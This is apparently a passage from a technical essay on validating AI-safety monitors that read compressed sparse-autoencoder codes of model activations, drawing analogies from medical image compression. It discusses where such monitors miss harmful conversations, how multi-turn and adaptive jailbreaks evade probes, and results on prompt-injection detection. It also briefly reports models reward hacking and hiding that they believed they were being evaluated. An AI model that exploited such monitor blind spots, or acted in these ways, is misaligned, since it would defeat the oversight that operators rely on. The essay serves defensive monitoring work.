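The network trained on uncompressed images did as well on images compressed 1,000 to 1 as on the originals, and that ratio is 40 times the highest in the national guidelines for mammograms. At 10,000 to 1 its AUROC fell by 0.14, but a network trained at that ratio scored only 0.06 below the original level. So more than half of the drop came from not training on heavily compressed images, and retraining could fix it. The rest probably reflects information lost in compression.

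Retraining at 10,000 to 1 also made the network worse on uncompressed images. Networks trained on a mixture of compression ratios did better at the two most extreme ratios than the network trained only on originals.

AUROC again makes the damage look small. At 5,000 to 1, the first network's AUROC fell by 0.03, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, fell by 0.07, from 0.75 to 0.68.

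These results don't show that a hospital can safely compress mammograms 1,000 to 1. The networks were only moderately accurate even on the originals, and they may have relied on coarse features that remain after almost any compression. A better classifier that used microcalcifications might fail at much lower compression ratios.

*Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (Ji, Yook and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks on the same images. The networks outline tumours on microscope slides of lung tissue and were trained only on lossless images. They are scored by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the pathologists' outline, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

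| Compression ratio | SegFormer | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
| 15 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| 20 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| 30 | 0.668 | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.684 |
| 80 | 0.546 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.591 |

SegFormer and MobileNetV3 scored almost the same on lossless images, but at 15 to 1 compression SegFormer's score had fallen more than twice as much. If a laboratory accepts a drop of up to 0.05, the highest tested ratio it could use is 10 to 1 for SegFormer, 20 to 1 for either ResNet and 30 to 1 for MobileNetV3. The slides are the same in every case, so the compression limit depends on the model as well as the images.

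A laboratory that switched networks would have to test the new one, because the evidence is too limited to predict the compression limit from the type of network. Ji and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks, an older design, tolerate compression better than transformers. But they tested only one transformer, SegFormer, and at 80 to 1 compression the convolutional ResNet-50 did just as badly.

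The networks also became less certain about where tumours ended before their overlap scores fell much. A monitor's scores could similarly drift towards the threshold while its detection rate stays high, so it makes sense for a retest to compare the scores as well as the alarms.

### Slides that look identical

Many slide scanners save images in the manufacturer's own format, and laboratories convert them to DICOM so that other software can read them. For some formats, the converter has to decompress and recompress the image. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) tested two such converters. A pathologist and several scientists saw no difference between original and converted images viewed side by side, but neural networks could often distinguish them.

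The researchers then trained cancer classifiers on slides from elsewhere and tested them on original and converted versions of their own hospital's slides. They varied the tissue, the training set, the resolution and the network, which gave 64 scenarios. In 59 of them, neither accuracy nor AUROC changed significantly. In the worst scenario, accuracy fell by about 4% and AUROC by 0.07. Some of the other significant changes were improvements.

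The 59 unchanged scenarios are reassuring, but they don't establish equivalence. Mayer and colleagues corrected their significance tests for multiple comparisons, which makes a real loss easier to miss, as in the thin-slice CT study. The worst result came from a classifier with a small training set and low-resolution input images. A laboratory with that setup would learn little from the average of the other 63 scenarios.

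### Compressing twice

One of the two converters raised the JPEG quality setting from the original scan's 80 to 90, which produced larger files. It still caused significant changes more often than the converter that kept the setting at 80. Mayer and colleagues suggest that recompressing with the original settings may be safer than using a higher quality. They present this as a hypothesis, because the converters also differed in how they joined overlapping parts of the scan.

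Compressing data a second time, even at a higher quality setting, could increase the error because of rounding. Suppose the first encoder divides a coefficient of 9 by a step size of 16 and rounds the result, 0.56, to 1. The decoder returns 16, an error of 7. A second encoder with a finer step size of 10 divides 16 by 10 and rounds 1.6 to 2, which decodes to 20 and raises the error to 11.

Compressing with a fine step and then a coarse one can also be worse than using only the coarse one. A coefficient of 6 becomes 10 with a step size of 10, and that 10 becomes 16 with a step size of 16, an error of 10. Compressing the original 6 directly with a step size of 16 gives 0, an error of 6. For the same reason, an image compressed 10 to 1 and later 20 to 1 can end up worse than one compressed 20 to 1 from the start.

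Recompressing an image with the same step size adds no further rounding error, as long as the encoder divides the image into the same blocks. The European Society of Radiology therefore told vendors to reuse the exact parameters, including tile sizes. It also noted that JPEG 2000 can store an image in quality layers, so a hospital that later needs smaller files can delete the finest layers instead of recompressing.

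Sparse codes made with TopK have a similar advantage. If an archive holds 128 active entries per token, deleting the weakest 64 gives exactly the code the same encoder would have produced with $k = 64$. The operator still has to test the monitor on the shorter codes.

Moving an archive to a new dictionary is risky if the operator has only the old codes. The old decoder has to rebuild the activations, and the new encoder then compresses the reconstructions. The new codes can't recover anything the old dictionary dropped, even if the new dictionary has an entry for it. The new encoder also learned from real activations, so it may handle reconstructions badly. An operator who still has the text and the model should recompute the activations. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the old dictionary and monitor for the old codes.

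### From synthetic examples to real traffic

Companies often can't train a monitor on real users' messages, because the messages are private or the harmful ones are too rare. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for activation probes is almost always synthetic.

A monitor that performs well on synthetic text may perform worse on other text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. One configuration caught 99.88% of synthetic attacks but only 86.20% of attacks in their original form. It also raised false alarms on 19.90% of original harmless records, compared with 3.21% of harmless records placed inside a standard wrapper. The overall detection rate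 of 94.77% depends mostly on how many records of each kind the test set contained.

Compression could make this shift easier or harder to handle. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, raw probes generally performed better on altered text, while Tillman and Mossing's results were mixed. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that compressed probes handled the shift better. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before its AI agents processed them. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages. It tested them on more synthetic messages, then on a set adjusted to resemble Rakuten's traffic, and then on production data.

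The probes on sparse codes found more of the personal information than the probes on raw activations, and their performance held up much better on real messages. Raw-activation probes with attention pooling did better than the simpler ones but still worse than the sparse-code probes. Rakuten put the sparse-code probes into production.

Goodfire was surprised by this and offers several explanations. The shift from synthetic to real text may have been larger than in earlier studies. The dictionary was only 8 times as wide as the activation vector, while earlier work mostly used 32 times, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts into fewer fragments. The probes also labelled individual tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the text was Japanese, which the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, does not officially support. On English text alone, sparse codes had no advantage. However, the comparison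 between languages used different dictionaries, and the Japanese one also used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't show that language was the cause.

In the report, the sparse-code probe found personal information with an F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model to find it. This is good evidence for reading a model's activations instead of its answers, but it isn't evidence for compression, because a probe on the raw activations would also have had that advantage. A smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched the sparse-code probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted.

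Goodfire had a commercial interest in the result, which covers only one task. Still, the test is the closest to what an operator needs, because the final data came from real use. Together with the earlier studies, it suggests that nobody can yet predict whether a shift in the data will favour raw activations or sparse codes. A compressed monitor that trails by 1 point on synthetic text might lead by 5 on real messages, or trail by 8. The operator therefore has to repeat the paired comparison on production traffic before relying on a margin measured on synthetic text.

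A probe can fail as badly in a new application as it can with real users. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on six models. The usual kind of probe had an AUROC near 1.00 on the standard test. In applications it had not been trained on, it raised false alarms on a median of 70% of clean conversations matched to the attacked ones, and on 94% of harmless look-alikes. A new probe, trained with matched harmless examples, reduced these rates to 6% and 10%.

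The researchers also changed the classifier and the training data separately. In familiar applications, the usual probe stopped 79% of successful attacks. A better classifier trained on the same data stopped 91%, and adding the new data raised this to 95%. The classifier therefore accounted for most of the improvement in detection. The drop in false alarms came from the data, so an operator who retested only the detection rate would have seen little reason to collect the matched examples.

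Generating more synthetic text of the same kind is unlikely to solve such problems. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations generated by each of four models. The amount of data a probe needed depended on how much variety it had to cover, not on how difficult each kind of conversation was. If the monitor moves to customer service calls, a few dozen of those calls may therefore help more than hundreds of additional chats.

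### General and specialized dictionaries

An operator may consider replacing a general dictionary with one trained on the text the monitor will read. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, dictionaries trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers explained 15 to 20% more variance on medical text than general Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. The paper's example entries include infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations from the medical dictionaries, and words such as "often" and "used" from a general one.

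These fidelity scores don't show that a monitor would detect more. But a dictionary trained on the wrong text can lack a concept altogether. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on chat conversations had entries for a model's refusals, but those trained on general text had none.

Specializing a compression network may also make it worse at handling unusual images. Høibø, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images*, compared image-compression networks trained on ordinary photographs with others trained on tissue slides. For one design, the average structural similarity to the original was 0.96 with the general network and 0.95 with the specialized one, so specialization brought no benefit even on tissue. On one odd patch, which probably contained pen marks, the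 general network scored 0.95, while the specialized one scored 0.85 and produced false colours. Training the specialized network on slides with randomly altered colours and blur raised its score to 0.94.

Text that a monitor should flag is often unlike the text a dictionary was trained on. A dictionary trained on medical conversations may represent drug names very well but do badly on a jailbreak written in code and pasted into a medical chat. The stress set for a specialized dictionary should therefore include harmful text from outside the specialty.

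An operator can fine-tune an existing dictionary instead of keeping it unchanged or training a new one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several ways of training dictionaries for chat models and found that they all worked about equally well. They recommend starting with a dictionary trained on general text and fine-tuning it on some chat data. Fine-tuning takes less compute than training a new dictionary, but both change the codes, so the monitor needs retesting either way.

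### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a language model changes its activations, so a probe and a dictionary trained on the old version receive inputs that differ from their training data.

In the invented example from earlier, the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless text differ by four standard deviations. If an update shifts every score by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold changes but AUROC does not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports a similar pattern.

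| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.10% | 82% |
| Up by 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.48% | 92% |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.02% | 66% |

At a million conversations a day, an upward shift in scores would produce about 4,800 false alarms instead of 1,000, and reviewers would notice within hours. A downward shift is more dangerous because the only visible sign is that reviewers have less to do. In both cases, the operator can restore the original performance by resetting the threshold, which requires a few thousand harmless conversations and no new training.

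A sparse code may react to an update more abruptly than raw activations do. If the update changes an activation vector by $\delta$, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ on the raw activations changes by $w \cdot \delta$, which is small when $\delta$ is small. With TopK, a tiny change can replace one active entry with another. For example, if $k = 64$ and the 64th and 65th highest scores are 1.00 and 0.99, raising the lower score by 0.02 removes the entry that had ranked 64th. A probe with a large weight on that entry will then give a quite different score. Pooling and the other active entries may soften the effect, so the operator has to measure it.

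After an update, it helps to make repairs one at a time, starting with the one that takes the least work. The operator can run the monitor unchanged, then reset the threshold, then retrain the probe on new codes from the old dictionary, and train a new dictionary only if that fails. The step at which performance recovers indicates what went wrong. If retraining the probe is enough, the old dictionary still captures the signal. The operator should make the same repairs to the raw monitor, because otherwise a comparison of the two monitors will mix the effect of the update with the effect of compression.

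Rakuten's design avoids part of this problem. Its monitor reads the activations of a separate small model that processes the same messages, so updating the main model doesn't change the monitor's inputs. However, the design requires running a second model, and the monitor has no access to the main model's internal representations. That is reasonable for finding phone numbers in a message, but it would not work for detecting whether the main model is being deceptive.

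### When the dictionary changes

Retraining a dictionary with the same settings does not reproduce it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learned substantially different entries when only the random starting point changed. Whenever a dictionary is retrained, the operator therefore has to retrain the probe, and an auditor has to recheck the labels on the dictionary's entries.

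The new monitor won't necessarily be worse. When Li and Shen repeated their test of safety controllers with a second, independently trained autoencoder, the average extra loss was similar. The operator should still read the conversations on which the old and new monitors disagree. If those that only the old monitor caught are mostly about one topic, the new dictionary may lack an entry for it.

Operators should compare every version of the compressed monitor with a well-tuned raw monitor on the current model, and check that it meets the minimum detection rate they set at the start. Comparing each version only with the one before lets small losses add up. With a margin of 2 points, five successive versions could each pass and together lower the detection rate by nearly 10 points.

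Frequent retesting increases the chance of rejecting a good monitor or approving a bad one at some point. A test with 90% power fails one equally good monitor in ten, so ten harmless updates carry a 65% chance of at least one failure. An operator may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the monitor passes. If the monitor is worse by the full margin, allowing three attempts with fresh cases raises its chance of approval from 2.5% to about 7%. It is better to decide in advance how many cases to add after a failure and to use an analysis that accounts for the repeated testing.

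### Which tests to repeat

Mayer and colleagues report that the College of American Pathologists recommends revalidating an entire slide-imaging system whenever someone modifies it. Applying this rule literally to a monitor would require thousands of harmful test cases after every small update. The following table gives a less demanding version, inferred from the evidence above. "Full comparison" means the paired test of raw and compressed monitors at the chosen operating point, including subgroups and stress cases.

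| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Software update that should not affect scores | Score a fixed set of texts and confirm that the results match |
| New threshold | Recalculate both error rates from existing scores, then confirm them on fresh cases |
| Alarms have more serious consequences | Set the acceptable error rates and the margin again, and check whether the existing test was large enough |
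| New application, language or typical conversation length | Full comparison on the new traffic, with matched harmless cases |
| New training examples for the probe | Full comparison, plus the edits that expose surface cues |
| Fine-tuned language model | False alarm rate before release, then fidelity scores and a full comparison |
| Different language model or layer | Everything, starting with a new dictionary |
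| Retrained or fine-tuned dictionary | Fidelity scores, a retrained probe, a full comparison and new checks of entry labels |
| Different number of active entries, sparsity rule or pooling method | A retrained probe and a full comparison |
| Archive converted from one dictionary to another | Full comparison on converted codes, using cases for which the original text still exists |

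## Deciding whether to deploy, and checking the monitor in use

The paired comparison estimates how much detection an operator loses by monitoring sparse codes. Whether that loss is acceptable depends largely on what happens after the monitor misses a harmful conversation. A miss may do little damage if the operator can search the same traffic again next month, but if the monitor was the only check before the user received the answer, the harm will already have happened by then.

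### Three roles and the evidence each needs

The European Society of Radiology distinguished between reading an image with legal responsibility for the report and looking at it for other reasons, such as comparing it with a newer scan. It wanted a higher quality threshold for first readings and suggested collecting feedback separately for each part of the workflow, depending on the risk.

By the same reasoning, a monitor can have three roles. The requirements in this table are inferences from the medical precedent and the evidence in earlier sections.

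| Role | What happens after a miss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis, such as searching stored codes for a new kind of misuse | The operator can search again if the text still exists | Fidelity scores and a modest test on enriched cases |
| Sorting cases for review by people or a larger model | Nobody reviews the case unless another monitor flags it | A paired comparison at the chosen operating point, with subgroups, stress cases and real traffic |
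| Sole automatic safeguard | The harmful answer reaches the user | The same comparison with a smaller margin in every important subgroup, attacks designed to evade this monitor, and a tested fallback |

Offline analysis needs the least evidence as long as the analyst only wants to find examples. To report that a kind of misuse is rare, the analyst needs a measured detection rate, because a search would also find almost nothing if the dictionary had no entry for that misuse.

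GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitoring in which AI models read transcripts of what a company's AI agents have already done and flag suspicious ones for people to review. OpenAI and Anthropic assess such monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. This evidence is weaker still for a monitor on sparse codes, because the dictionary may represent invented transcripts better or worse than real ones.

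A monitor meant to sort cases can end up making final decisions too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests a cascade with two thresholds. A probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a larger language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

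The cascade uses the larger model only when the probe gives an uncertain score, so the larger model can't catch a harmful request that the probe scores below the lower threshold. Compression may cause such misses by removing the signal the probe needs. If the compressed monitor clears 6% of harmful requests outright, the cascade can catch at most 94%, however good the larger model is. The operator should therefore compare how many harmful requests the raw and compressed monitors score below that threshold.

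Adding a second monitor that reads all the traffic improves protection. Suppose the second monitor misses 20% of harmful conversations, independently of the first. If compression raises the first monitor's miss rate from 11% to 18%, the share of harmful conversations that both miss rises only from 2.2% to 3.6%. The benefit is smaller if both monitors tend to miss the same conversations.

Even monitors on raw activations seem inadequate as the only safeguard against determined attackers. The probe that the Gemini researchers selected missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. The researchers also acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence.

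### A verdict on one invented monitor

Suppose the operator of the invented chat service has set a 2-point margin and named non-English conversations as a subgroup in advance. The monitor sorts conversations for a larger model to check. At the same false alarm rate, the raw monitor catches 1,182 of 1,313 harmful conversations and the compressed one catches 1,169.

| Harmful cases | Number | Caught only by raw | Caught only by compressed | Loss, in points | 95% interval |
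|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,313 | 40 | 27 | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| Non-English | 200 | 17 | 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 |
| English | 1,113 | 23 | 24 | −0.1 | −1.3 to 1.1 |

The overall difference is not statistically significant. The compressed monitor still fails, because the interval includes losses above 2 points.

Collecting more cases would narrow the interval, but the average loss of 1 point would still combine a serious loss of 7 points in other languages with no apparent loss in English. The average also depends on the share of non-English cases in the test set, which is 15%. If 40% of the service's harmful conversations were in other languages, the same monitor would lose about 2.7 points overall. If the operator had chosen a 3-point margin and ignored subgroups, the monitor would have passed despite the 7-point loss.

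The reasonable decision is to use sparse codes for English and raw activations for everything else. On these test cases, with perfect sorting by language, the combination would have caught 1,183 conversations, one more than the raw monitor alone.

Approving the compressed monitor for English after it has failed the overall test gives it a second chance to pass, so the operator should have written this option into the plan beforehand. Splitting the accepted 2.5% risk of a wrong approval between the two tests corrects for this. It raises the upper limit for English from 1.1 to 1.3 points, which is still below the margin. Without such a plan, the operator would do better to confirm the English result on new cases.

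The 200 non-English cases may cover twenty languages with ten cases each, which is too few to show where the compressed monitor works less well. If most of the 17 conversations that only the raw monitor caught are in two languages, that is a reason to collect more cases in those languages, but not to approve the compressed monitor for the other eighteen.

Splitting the traffic also requires software to identify the language, and that software will sometimes be wrong, especially when a conversation mixes languages or consists mostly of computer code. The operator can send doubtful conversations to the raw monitor, but should then test the whole arrangement, including the language detector, as a single monitor. Each branch needs its own threshold, because scores on codes and raw activations are on different scales.

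The arrangement also saves less storage. With the illustrative sizes used earlier, a million tokens take 8.2 gigabytes as raw activations and 0.2 as codes. If 85% of the tokens are in English, the mixture takes about 1.4 gigabytes, which saves 83%, compared with 97% for codes alone. The operator should check that this smaller saving still justifies training and maintaining a dictionary.

### A quality loop for images and for codes

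A monitor that passed its tests may work worse a few months later, even if no one has changed it, because users change what they write. The European Society of Radiology told hospitals to check the quality of image compression over time. It sketched a system for doing this, in which software adjusts each image's compression to meet a quality threshold and staff revise the threshold using diagnostic evidence.

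A JPEG 2000 encoder can target a chosen PSNR directly instead of trying several settings. All images in a workflow share the same thresholds, although the software may apply separate thresholds to the whole image and to regions a radiologist has marked.

The society called the feedback from diagnostic evidence central to the system's success. Without it, the software would keep enforcing a quality score that might have little to do with diagnosis. The society suggested starting with one resolution and one viewing setting for each kind of examination, and it thought even this would be better than relying on compression ratios.

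Nobody appears to have published an equivalent loop for monitors on sparse codes, but each part has a plausible counterpart.

| Images | Sparse codes |
|---|---|
| Calculate a quality score for each image | Calculate the reconstruction error for each conversation |
| Compress less if the score is too low | Fall back to the raw monitor if the error is too high |
| Revise the thresholds using diagnostic evidence | Revise them using conversations that both monitors scored and people labelled |
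| Keep the original, at least until the first report | Keep the text and the model, and raw activations for a sample |

For a difficult conversation, falling back to raw activations is safer than keeping more dictionary entries, because a probe trained on codes with 64 entries may give misleading scores on codes with 128.

The feedback can come from double reading, in which two readers assess the same case. Here, the raw and compressed monitors assess the same conversations, and people label some of them. Choosing which ones to label at random from ordinary traffic would be very inefficient. In the invented service, 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitors disagree on about 5% of the harmful ones. Reviewers who read 100 random conversations a day would see a harmful one every 100 days on average, and a harmful one on which the monitors disagree about every five and a half years.

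Sampling from the conversations where the monitors disagree is far better. If each monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and they share half of their false alarms, they disagree on about 1,000 harmless and 5 harmful conversations a day. Reviewers who read 100 of these a day would find about 15 harmful ones a month. That is too few to verify a 2-point margin again, but enough to notice if only the raw monitor caught nearly all of them.

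The operator still needs user reports, investigations and occasional tests with new harmful cases to find conversations that both monitors miss, because the monitors do not disagree on those.

Running the raw probe alongside the compressed monitor takes little extra computation if the probe runs while the model is processing the text. An operator who runs the raw probe on all traffic may as well act on its alarms. In the invented test, the two monitors together caught 1,209 of the 1,313 conversations, or 92%, compared with 90% for the raw monitor alone. But they would also produce about 50% more false alarms, so the operator would have to raise both thresholds and measure detection again before concluding that the combination works better.

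Storage is the harder problem if the comparison happens later. A million conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, produce about 16 terabytes of raw activations daily at one layer, whereas a random 1% takes about 160 gigabytes. The operator should also keep the raw activations for every disagreement and every fallback, which roughly doubles the total if 1% of conversations trigger a fallback. For other conversations, the operator can keep the text and the exact version of the model, then recompute the activations if needed.

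If an operator suspends a user because of an alarm, the input that produced the score is part of the evidence, and deleting it would make an appeal difficult to assess. Hospitals face a related question when they compress images after the first reading. The society left open whether the original or the later copy is the legally relevant one.

The society was also wary of building compression into each scanner, because one department could end up with many compression schemes to check. A company where every team trains its own dictionary would have the same problem, since each dictionary would have its own error threshold and stream of disagreements.

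### When reconstruction error triggers a fallback

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that a system can use reconstruction error to decide when to stop using a dictionary. The study used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written class names. The researchers steered CLIP by using a sparse autoencoder to strengthen the dictionary entries active for each picture, then adding the resulting change to the picture's activation vector. When the dictionary represents a picture badly, part of the added change is wrong.

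They calculated the fraction of variance unexplained for each picture separately. If it exceeded a threshold, the system left the picture unsteered. The threshold needed no labels, because the team set it at a high percentile of the errors on training pictures. They trained one dictionary on three collections of pictures and tested it on those and six others. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the results included these:

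| Pictures | Accuracy without steering | Always steering | Steering with fallback | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| CUB-200, birds | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN, scenes | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Caltech101, objects | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

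The fallback removed nearly all the harm on birds, aircraft and scenes by almost never steering. It also removed most of the benefit on Caltech101, where steering helped even though the reconstruction error was often high.

On the satellite images, with a stricter threshold at the 90th percentile, the system left almost half of the images unsteered, and accuracy was 30.4%, lower than when it steered every image. So the error did not identify the images that steering harmed. In the published results for another collection, Tiny-ImageNet, leaving 0.7% of the images unsteered seems to lower accuracy by 1.1 points, which is impossible if nothing else changed.

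Chatzoudis and colleagues changed a classifier's activations, whereas a monitor only reads them, so a monitor needs different thresholds, though they can be set by the same method. An operator could send a conversation to the raw monitor when the conversation's error exceeds the 99th percentile for ordinary conversations. At a million conversations a day, this would initially affect about 10,000. The percentile has to be calculated over conversations rather than tokens, because if 1% of tokens exceed a threshold, nearly every 2,000-token conversation will contain at least one of them.

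If the fallback rate climbs from 1% to 4% in a week, the service is probably receiving text unlike the dictionary's training data. The operator should identify that text and repeat the comparison on it.

But reconstruction error is a poor way to find harmful conversations whose signal the code has dropped. In the earlier example of a failed code, harmful text lies 2 units further along the direction the monitor needs. Dropping that direction adds 2², or 4, to the squared error of a harmful text. Suppose the code also leaves an average squared error of 15 in ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 5. An alert that goes off for 1% of harmless texts would catch fewer than a tenth of the harmful ones. The operator needs double reading as well as error alerts, because a text with normal reconstruction error can still be misjudged.

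### Activation monitors in production

Accounts published in 2026 describe activation monitors working alongside other safeguards. Google DeepMind's work on probes informed the misuse monitors now deployed in public versions of Gemini. Those probes read raw activations and, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

Anthropic had a strong reason to look for a cheaper defence against jailbreaks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its earlier one added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how widely Anthropic could use it. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at very similar designs, which combine low-compute probes with a stronger classifier.

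OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes these probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. The other layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal problems missing from a fixed test set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes that confine a model, and safeguards that block harmful output.

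Anthropic is also developing tools other than sparse autoencoders that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one language model turns an activation vector into a written description and another rebuilds the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description is therefore also a lossy summary, and it may omit information a monitor needs even when reconstruction is good.

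Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. This is a good example of how a tool can be useful for offline analysis even if it isn't reliable enough to use on its own.

Probes on sparse codes are simpler than these tools and easier to test, but little public evidence from production justifies using them as the only safeguard. The main published example is Rakuten's filter for personal information, which is much easier to define than deception or dangerous intent.

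Developers may nevertheless come to depend more on activation monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that activation probes caught some reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) that monitors of written reasoning missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and this was research on open models, not a production test.

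If monitors of written reasoning become less effective, an activation monitor that started out as one layer of several may become the only one that catches certain behaviour. The evidence that justified using it might then no longer be enough, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

### What belongs in the validation record

The European Society of Radiology requires facilities to have written procedures for checking their image systems, including compression. The following record adapts that idea to the invented monitor. It should be detailed enough for someone outside the team to repeat the test and understand the decision.

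| Item | Entry for the invented monitor |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect users seeking instructions for unauthorized break-ins, with at most one alarm per conversation |
| Role | Select conversations for a larger model to check, with a list of the other safeguards in place |
| System tested | Exact versions of the model, layer, dictionary, probe and language detector, with the sparsity rule, pooling method and thresholds |
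| Rules fixed before the test | A 2-point margin, a 0.1% false alarm rate, a minimum detection rate, and a non-English subgroup |
| Test cases | Numbers, sources, labelling procedure, and checks for overlap with training data |
| Results | Paired counts and intervals for each group, false alarms, stress cases, and edits that expose surface cues |
| Decision | Sparse codes for English, raw activations for other languages and doubtful cases |
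| Checks in use | Review of 100 disagreements a day, and a fallback at the 99th percentile of reconstruction error |
| Retained data | Text and model version, with raw activations for disagreements, fallbacks and a random 1% |
| Known gaps | Too few cases to judge any single non-English language |
| Responsibility | The person who approved the monitor, the person who can switch it off, and the next review date |
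| Changes that require retesting | New model, dictionary, probe, traffic or role |

The record should include both monitors' scores on every test case, not just their detection rates. The confidence interval for the difference between the rates depends on how many cases only one monitor caught, and detection rates of 90% and 89% are compatible with 13 such cases or with more than 200. With the individual scores, the operator can also test the next version of the monitor on the same cases and see which conversations it has started to miss.
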